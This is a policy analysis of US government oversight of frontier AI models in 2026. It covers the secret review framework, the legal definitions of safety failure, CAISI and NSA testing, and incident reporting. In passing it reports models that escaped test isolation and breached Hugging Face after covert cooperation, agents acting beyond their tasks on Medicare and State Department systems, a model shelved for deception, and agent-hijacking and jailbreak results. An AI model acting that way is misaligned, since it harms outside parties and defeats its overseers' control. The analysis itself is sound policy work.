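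The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of August 1. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) had hoped in late July that it would clarify what counts as a frontier model, how the review works and whether it is really voluntary. But Constantin (2026) reported on August 3, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House had declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official justified this to reporters by saying that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean that the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

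The government did show the framework to some companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported the invitation on the same day, and leading technology companies met officials at the White House on August 4. The government therefore kept the framework from the public, and apparently from most of Congress, but not from the businesses under review.

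More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't done so. A month later, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

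### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a group that says it works to prevent the United States from becoming more authoritarian, requested the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. The law lets anyone request federal records and requires agencies to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The group sued the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury and BIS on September 1, after the agencies produced no documents.

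The science office soon released 132 almost completely redacted pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy from the group, wrote that the documents revealed almost nothing beyond the involvement of the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects:

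- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE
- the identity of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

On October 30 the government refused to release any records on its AI testing framework, despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The cyber director's office had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and said it couldn't separate out even part of a record for release. But it had to supply an index, and Bot Mutiny's account of that index is the best public description of the documents.

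The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records, totaling 46 pages, are the messages to developers about trusted partners. The last record is a draft of the executive order dated May 24, which the government identified as its record on legal authority. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The government's main argument for withholding the framework is national security. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage" and relied on the exemption for classified information. But in August the official had spoken of the framework as unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified all or part of the document later. Protect Democracy had assumed the framework was unclassified when it wrote its request, and had specifically left out the benchmark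 and the thresholds.

The government also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats. That law seems to fit the trusted partner lists, which came from companies, better than it fits a set of rules that the government wrote. The government also claimed that the partner lists were exempt as confidential business information, and that the draft order was protected as presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

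Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6, and the White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A test of hacking ability may contain real software weaknesses and working methods of exploiting them, so publishing it could help attackers. Publication would also make the scores unreliable. The questions can end up in developers' training data, and a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. A developer that wanted to avoid review could instead train a model to score just below the threshold.

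A voluntary program also needs some confidentiality to attract developers, who show the government unreleased products and customer lists. If officials published whatever they received, a developer might reasonably share less next time.

These arguments cover some of the withheld items much better than others:

| Withheld item | Does the case for secrecy cover it? |
|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and the hacking threshold | Yes. Publication could help attackers and would spoil the test |
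| Names of trusted partners | Partly. A list would show spies where to look for access and rivals where to look for customers, but the criteria for choosing partners could be public |
| CAISI's reports on particular models | Partly. Testers can publish their findings without the questions, and can wait until developers have fixed any flaws |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Hardly. They had already been on a public website |
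| Text of the framework | Only where it describes the benchmark or the threshold |
| Terms for joining GOLD EAGLE | Only where they reveal how participants protect their systems |
| Legal authority for the program | No. A hacker gains nothing from knowing which statute an agency relies on |

CAISI could publish useful test results without revealing much sensitive detail, as OpenAI did when it announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI described how the model performed on hacking tests and where it fell short, and nobody could build an attack from the description. CAISI's reports would be more credible than OpenAI's because CAISI isn't selling the model.

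The framework is the most important disputed item. The executive order already revealed the basic steps, the length of the government's access and the officials in charge. Describing how a company applies, or how long it should wait for an answer, seems unlikely to endanger anyone. Most of the framework's seven pages may discuss the classified test, which would make the government's position more reasonable than it looks, but the government could still black out the sensitive lines and release the rest.

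Keeping the rules secret causes problems beyond the risk of favoritism. Protect Democracy points out that companies left off the partner list can't find out why, and that Congress can't oversee a program it hasn't seen. It also argues that secrecy makes safety research harder. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on the incident and two outside research groups had published their own analysis. Other developers could learn from both, but they still can't find out whether the government's review checks for this kind of failure, so they don't know whether they should test for it themselves or the NSA already does.

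## How does the agency in charge change what counts as a safety failure?

An agency usually treats something as a safety failure only if it resembles the harm described in the agency's governing law. BIS has to show that an adversary could get hold of a model, and the Pentagon has to show that someone could tamper with it. Neither has much legal reason to care whether a model deceives its developers or harms a teenager who talks to it. Since October 2026, a White House task force led by the director of national intelligence has also demanded reports about models that misbehave on their own, but it has no independent legal power to block a deployment.

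### How a law shapes what officials notice

A legislature names a harm in a statute. The agency hires people who know how to find that harm and gives them forms, databases and tests to find it with. The statute also limits the remedies these people can use, so they learn to concentrate on problems that those remedies can address.

At BIS, for example, licensing officers look at what an item is, where it is going and who will use it. If an officer noticed that a model gave dangerous advice to depressed users, the officer couldn't use this in a license decision, because it has no bearing on who receives the item. The officer might tell a colleague at another agency, but would more likely go back to reviewing applications.

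Research on organizations supports this account. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that a strong sense of mission makes an agency good at its central task but leads its staff to put less energy into everything else. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes an extreme case. For decades after the Second World War, American nuclear planners estimated the damage from a bomb almost entirely from its blast, even though fire would often destroy a larger area. The air force had spent the war learning how to destroy particular buildings with explosives, and afterwards kept paying for research on blast. Blast damage became easy to calculate, and planners left out fire damage because they believed nobody could predict it.

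Government testing of AI models could come to favor the dangers that are easiest to measure. Hacking ability is relatively easy to score, because a program can check whether an attack worked. A tendency to deceive is much harder to measure, especially in a model that may recognize when it is being tested. If an agency invests only in hacking tests, it will get better at them, and its staff may come to regard other dangers as too vague to assess.

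CAISI's mandate narrowed to national security in June 2025, which allows a before-and-after comparison. The comparison is rough because a new administration with different views about regulation had taken over a few months earlier. RUSI places the narrower mandate in a wider pattern that scholars call "securitisation", in which officials recast an issue as an existential threat and a smaller group makes the decisions.

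Senior officials can also decide what they want before looking for a law to support it. That may have happened in June, when Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that taking the models offline was the goal. If so, the export statute didn't lead anyone to notice the problem. It still affected the response, because Lutnick had to describe the danger as diversion to foreign military intelligence and write an order about foreigners. An agency's legal mission probably explains what its career staff look for better than it explains what a cabinet secretary wants.

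### What each law treats as a failure

The export test is mainly about where a model might end up, for example, whether there is an "unacceptable risk" that it will reach a foreign military-intelligence user.

The Pentagon's two supply chain statutes are about the risk of tampering, for example that someone might "maliciously introduce unwanted function". A product that works badly for innocent reasons doesn't fit that description well.

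The NSA's threshold is classified. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the assessments as a measure of models' "offensive capabilities". None of the executive order's other aims is about harm to a model's users. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists these aims as rapid innovation, work with the private sector, stronger cyber defenses and protection of American intellectual property.

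Safety laws mostly define failures by the harm they cause. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to the "death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health", a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the AI Office. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which includes foreseeable "negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" or society as a whole.

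The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It covers much of what the American security agencies worry about, as well as models that act against their developers' wishes. If a developer doesn't deal with a serious systemic risk, the European Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it if it refuses.

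California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is much narrower. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
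- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't halt a release. Officials are still working out how to apply the law, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects their choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

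### The breach at Hugging Face

These definitions can be applied to a real case from July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. It later emerged that the agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, had been cooperating covertly before the attack (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*,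 2026).

Anthropic had disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, and in August Meta became the third major developer to report that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan (2026).

California officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Their conclusion is easy to understand under most of the state's definition of a reportable incident, since the breach wasn't known to have killed or injured anyone. The part about deception is a closer call, because the agents cooperated covertly and escaped controls during a test of hacking, not deception. But the state would also have had to find that their behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

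OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. It also says that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators, not through official reporting systems.

A safety law can therefore miss an important failure too. California's law seems to have missed this one because legislators set the threshold so high, not because they chose the wrong kind of agency. An official who must wait for a death or a billion-dollar loss can't do much about a near miss, even one that shows how a larger disaster might happen.

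### Five cases under five tests

Applying each law to the same five cases below makes the differences between the laws easier to see. Two of the cases, the Fable 5 jailbreak and Anthropic's refusal of certain military uses, led to the government actions of March and June. The other three need a short explanation.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

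OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to safety chief Saachi Jain. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

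Harm to vulnerable users is an older concern. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions.

| Case | Export agency | Defense buyer | Intelligence tester | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Who acted |
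|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak exposes a model's hacking ability | Could act if an adversary might use it | Could refuse to buy the model | Could measure the ability but not block release | Could demand better safeguards | Could not act on the jailbreak alone | Commerce, through export controls |
| An agent breaches a Medicare portal | Could not act on the breach itself | Could refuse to buy the agent | Could not act | Could demand a report if the breach was serious enough | Probably could not act | OpenAI disclosed it; Australia began planning new rules |
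| GPT-6.1 Astra fails alignment tests | Could not act on the test results alone | Could refuse to buy the model | Could not act | Could demand fixes or restrict a European release | Could seek a fine if release broke OpenAI's published framework | OpenAI, by shelving the model |
| A vendor refuses some military uses | Could not act | Could exclude the vendor, according to the D.C. Circuit | Could not act | Could not act | Could not act | The Pentagon, through its designation |
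| A chatbot harms a vulnerable user | Could not act | Could not act | Could not act | Could demand a report and fixes if the harm was serious | Probably could not act | The family, through the courts; the FTC, through a general inquiry |

BIS and the Pentagon each acted in the case that its own statute covered, or that its lawyers could interpret the statute to cover. In the other cases, either agency could at most decline to buy the product. The fourth case also shows that people can disagree about whether a safeguard reduces risk or adds to it, since the Pentagon treated Anthropic's safeguard as a risk.

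The EU AI Act covers the most cases because it addresses several kinds of harm and gives officials a range of remedies. But the AI Office can act on a problem only if it finds out about it and decides it is serious enough to pursue.

OpenAI applied a broader idea of failure to GPT-6.1 Astra than any American agency does. It held the model back for being deceptive, although the model hadn't injured anyone or reached an adversary. SB 53 could support such a decision if OpenAI's published safety framework includes the alignment standard, since the law requires the company to follow that framework. But OpenAI wrote the framework, so it has a large say in what counts as breaking it.

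### What the security tests miss

The largest omission is misaligned behavior, meaning actions a model takes against the intentions of its developer or user. The Hugging Face breach showed that models might attack a target nobody had asked them to attack. The NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do when someone asks it to hack, so a government tester could correctly find that a model is highly skilled at hacking and learn almost nothing about whether it will stay in the environment its developer confines it to.

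In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had found and submitted a real form on a State Department website after the practice copy it was supposed to fill out failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. A much weaker model that scored close to zero on a hacking benchmark could have done the same thing, because it required no hacking ability.

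Government testing can also come too late, because models can now do damage outside the company before anyone proposes to release them. Executive Order 14409 sets up access before a planned release, but developers were still testing the models involved in the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 does at least require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

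Harm to domestic users is almost entirely outside the security agencies' concerns. If a chatbot encourages an American teenager to harm himself, no adversary is involved, and a license requirement for foreigners wouldn't protect him. Other bodies, including the FTC, address such harms to some extent. California also has a law on companion chatbots that requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured people sue.

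This division of labor would work reasonably well if the government paid similar attention to both kinds of danger, but in 2026 it responded much faster to the first. Commerce imposed export controls within about a day of Jassy's warning, while the FTC's 2025 inquiry collected information about products that millions of people were already using. This is partly because the law usually requires the FTC to build a case before it can act.

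### What the security tests catch

A consumer regulator would also have trouble with the Fable 5 jailbreak. The FTC's unfairness test depends on injury to consumers, but a foreign intelligence officer who gets working exploit code from a model isn't injured by it, and the people he attacks may never have used the product.

The FTC could stretch its test to cover some of these cases. It has acted against makers of "stalkerware", apps that let customers secretly track other people's phones, because of the harm to the people being tracked. But those apps are sold for spying, while a frontier model has many ordinary uses, and its dangerous use may depend on a flaw that only a few experts know about. The FTC would also have trouble judging how a foreign military might use that flaw, because it doesn't normally handle that kind of information.

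Security agencies also think about failure differently from most product regulators. An engineer can estimate how often a brake will fail on the road and decide whether that rate is acceptable. But if a jailbreak works once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker can keep trying until it works and then share the result. Security officials are trained to expect deliberate opponents, so they are less likely to find a low average rate reassuring.

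The theft of model weights is probably the clearest example. If the thief was an adversary, a security agency would regard the theft as a disaster as soon as it happened. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to weights becomes a critical safety incident only when someone dies or is injured. The EU's code of practice is better because it classes the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach that a developer should report within five days.

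### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn, the security agencies' narrow definition had become awkward for the White House. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a September Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

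On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its two pages describe four layers of control for frontier models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains. Each company should:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways
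- have an internal team check that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results and make sure that problems get fixed

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks as members. The group must produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities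 and on the federal government's responsibilities.

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said that developers must immediately report incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with military uses, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

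### Has the definition of failure widened?

The task force has widened what counts as a safety failure. It used twenty incomplete visa applications to demand reports from the whole industry, although they gave nothing to an adversary and did no known damage to a government system. BIS, the Pentagon's supply chain office and the NSA's testers would have had little reason to treat them as a failure. The task force also put control of models on its list of risks, next to hacking and biological weapons.

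The accord's language also goes beyond foreign threats, because monitoring for alignment means looking for bad behavior that comes from the model itself. The rest of the scheme resembles the internal controls, auditors and board committees that public companies use for their accounts. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees that system. Whether or not he was involved in the accord, a former financial regulator may be more comfortable with this approach than a career intelligence officer would be, so who leads an agency can matter as well as which agency is in charge.

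Efforts to address harm to users have made less progress. According to The Straits Times, the outside auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that escapes from a test, but it could miss a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night, because that chatbot may be working as intended.

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the Force will deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies. Ferguson is a more direct representative for consumers, since he chaired the FTC when it began the 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots. But the science advisers' three topics don't include consumer harm, unless the advisers read "accountability" very broadly.

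Research on agencies with several missions suggests that user protection will struggle. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber argued that such agencies tend to neglect secondary goals that are hard to measure or that conflict with the main one. For example, when Congress created the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks, it brought in agencies that also handled boating safety and natural disasters. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argued in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006) that the merger pressured those agencies to move resources from their older work to security. Ferguson still has the FTC's staff and powers, so he doesn't depend entirely on the task force, but its agenda may influence how he uses them.

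The choice of official to receive incident reports also suggests a focus on security. The Force put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues", according to Stan. The three named categories are familiar to security officials. Deception during an alignment test would have to count as an "other issue", and an injury to a user might not fit any category.

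Michael's record could also make companies less candid about incidents. He wrote the memo behind Anthropic's designation and has defended using export controls to keep AI companies in line. A company that reports an embarrassing incident gives him information the government could use against it. The administration may have recognized this problem. In November the Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site.

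Companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta (2026), *AI Goes Off Script*). In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment and six more incidents (Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, but Hoefer notes that these are voluntary too. Companies might even end up writing the official definition of a safety failure, because Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

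Reports from frontier developers will also miss some incidents, however broad the definition. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may not know that someone is using it this way. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents.

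The task force has the most trouble with remedies. Its first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed by Stan. If a developer reported tomorrow that a model was as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to release it anyway, the task force could complain publicly or ask its members to use their own agencies' powers. The Pentagon could refuse to buy the model. Commerce could send another letter, but would again have to say the danger was a foreign adversary.

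Ferguson might have a better option. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which it has long taken to include breaking privacy promises, even those no law required. If a company told customers that it followed the accord and then ignored its own alignment monitoring, the FTC could argue that it had misled them. The case would depend on what the company had said and whether customers cared about it. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a developer that promised nothing or openly admitted that its model was deceptive.

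## Do security agencies produce better safety evidence?

Security agencies can produce better evidence about dangers that depend on secret knowledge, such as nuclear weapons design. For other dangers, the public record doesn't show that they do. The most useful model tests the US government has published came from CAISI, a measurement center rather than an intelligence agency, and many of those tests used public benchmarks. The NSA's tests may be better, but nobody outside the government can check them.

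### The nuclear classifier

Someone testing whether a model gives out dangerous information has to be able to recognize that information. Academic experts can do this in most fields, but American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. Most AI developers therefore have few staff who are allowed to know what a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons would contain.

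The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the NNSA. It separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors.

Because NNSA couldn't share its secrets with Anthropic and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic was allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on about 300 artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms. It did somewhat worse with real users, raising false alarms when people discussed news from the Middle East, so Anthropic had another model review flagged conversations in context.

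Three hundred prompts is a small test, and a determined weapons designer might phrase requests differently. But a university could not have supplied those prompts. NNSA contributed them as a partner, without power over Claude's release. The stop-work orders NNSA issued to Anthropic in 2026 show how a dispute elsewhere in the government can disrupt such a partnership, though whether they affected the classifier isn't public.

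### Early access

Government testers can also get models before the public does. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The developers supply versions with weaker safeguards so testers can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

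OpenAI described one good result in September 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. It found two software flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought were useless to an attacker. CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent and took control of its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

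CAISI's testers needed skill and OpenAI's cooperation to find this attack. They did not, as far as anyone has said, need classified information.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI's published evaluations are fairly detailed. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

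These large differences matter to anyone choosing a model. But Lutnick announced the results as a win for the United States, saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published the opposite result.

Its next DeepSeek evaluation partly answers that. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the Chinese model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation was also careful. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two non-public ones, whose answers DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

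CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, and CAISI then scales the abilities so that every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months.

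This is good evidence about capability, but it doesn't cover V4's safeguards. CAISI covered both capability and safeguards in July 2026, when it and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results within a week of the model's launch and before the planned release of its weights, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

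The first test used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model had to turn each flaw into a working attack and got credit for partial progress. The most serious outcome was running its own code on the target, which Kimi K3 never did. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test simulated a break-in at a company with about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

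The two institutes acknowledged the limits of their work. The simulated company had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. Kimi's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University had developed and made public. The use of a public benchmark weakens the claim that security agencies have better tests, since a university team could have run much of this evaluation.

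### Which models the public learns about

The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, but the halt evidently did not cover Chinese models. The Kimi report came out afterward. CAISI also released an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 17 (NIST, 2026), and NIST's list of CAISI's work includes a later item on GLM-5.3.

These reports include American models mostly for comparison. In late 2024, by contrast, the center and its British counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The public therefore learns least from the current reports about the models that are best at hacking.

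CAISI has also stopped publishing some findings about Chinese models. In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in an August letter that the latest evaluations no longer included such results (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

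### The NSA's tests

The strongest argument for the NSA is that its staff know how intelligence services break into computers. Public benchmarks usually use old flaws and simplified networks, whereas the NSA can test a model against unpublished methods. In a June letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called this expertise "critical", although he also asked the White House to let CAISI publish (Senator Budd's office (2026)).

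The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). One aim is to speed up the agency's own purchases of AI (Bennet, 2026, *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*). An agency that tests models and is also keen to buy them has some reason to want them to be powerful and available.

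The NSA's results are hard to check, even for the company that built the model. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a developer can't opt out of the assessment and may never learn the result. It quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, describing "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The director must consult other officials, but the order doesn't require them to repeat the tests. The federation wants independent assessors to repeat them.

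CAISI's DeepSeek V4 report gives a small example of how outside checks help. In a note under its results, CAISI said its scores on one well-known programming benchmark tended to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of how it set up the test. It knew this only because others had run the same benchmark. If a similar setup problem lowered a model's score on the NSA's test, the agency might conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

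The NSA also has a reason to withhold what it finds. It defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and unreported software flaws help it do that. It reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its attack tool. Hackers used the tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The agency does sometimes report flaws, as in 2020, when it told Microsoft about a serious one in Windows. But if a new model found many such flaws during testing, the public would have to trust the NSA to report them.

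### CAISI's missing director

CAISI could act as a more open counterweight to the NSA, but its leadership has been unstable in 2026. The AI researcher Collin Burns became director in April and held the post for four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed his departure on the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Chris Fall took over and left in July after three months. Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure both a resignation and an ouster. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since then, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent head.

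Lutnick invited the White House science adviser and the national cyber director to co-manage the center about six months before the staff moves planned for October, according to the report relayed by Reuters. ABC News found critics who feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, and others who thought the White House connection could bring the center influence and money.

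There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. CAISI's technical staff kept working through the turmoil, and the Kimi K3 results appeared within days of Fall's departure. The greater risk is probably to what CAISI chooses to test and publish. A director who may lose the job within months would find it hard to insist on publishing bad news about an American company.

### What will a company tell an agency that can shut it down?

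Testers rely on developers for much of their information, and a developer can choose whether to tell them about failed experiments, near misses and behavior it only partly understands. Before June 2026, a company that shared such information with CAISI was giving it to a laboratory with no power over the company. Then Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that CAISI handles the analysis when BIS restricts a model. A company now has to consider that what it tells the testers could become the basis for an export control letter.

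The government forced Fable 5 off the market a day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned the June jailbreak report's finding to officials. As a result, researchers may hesitate to tell the government about the next weakness they find, especially if their employer has invested in the developer or sells its models.

It is hard to show that developers have withheld safety information. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more incidents after June, but many involved other organizations' systems, so they might have become public anyway. The information most at risk of being withheld is what only the developer knows, and outsiders could not tell that it was missing.

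### The aviation comparison

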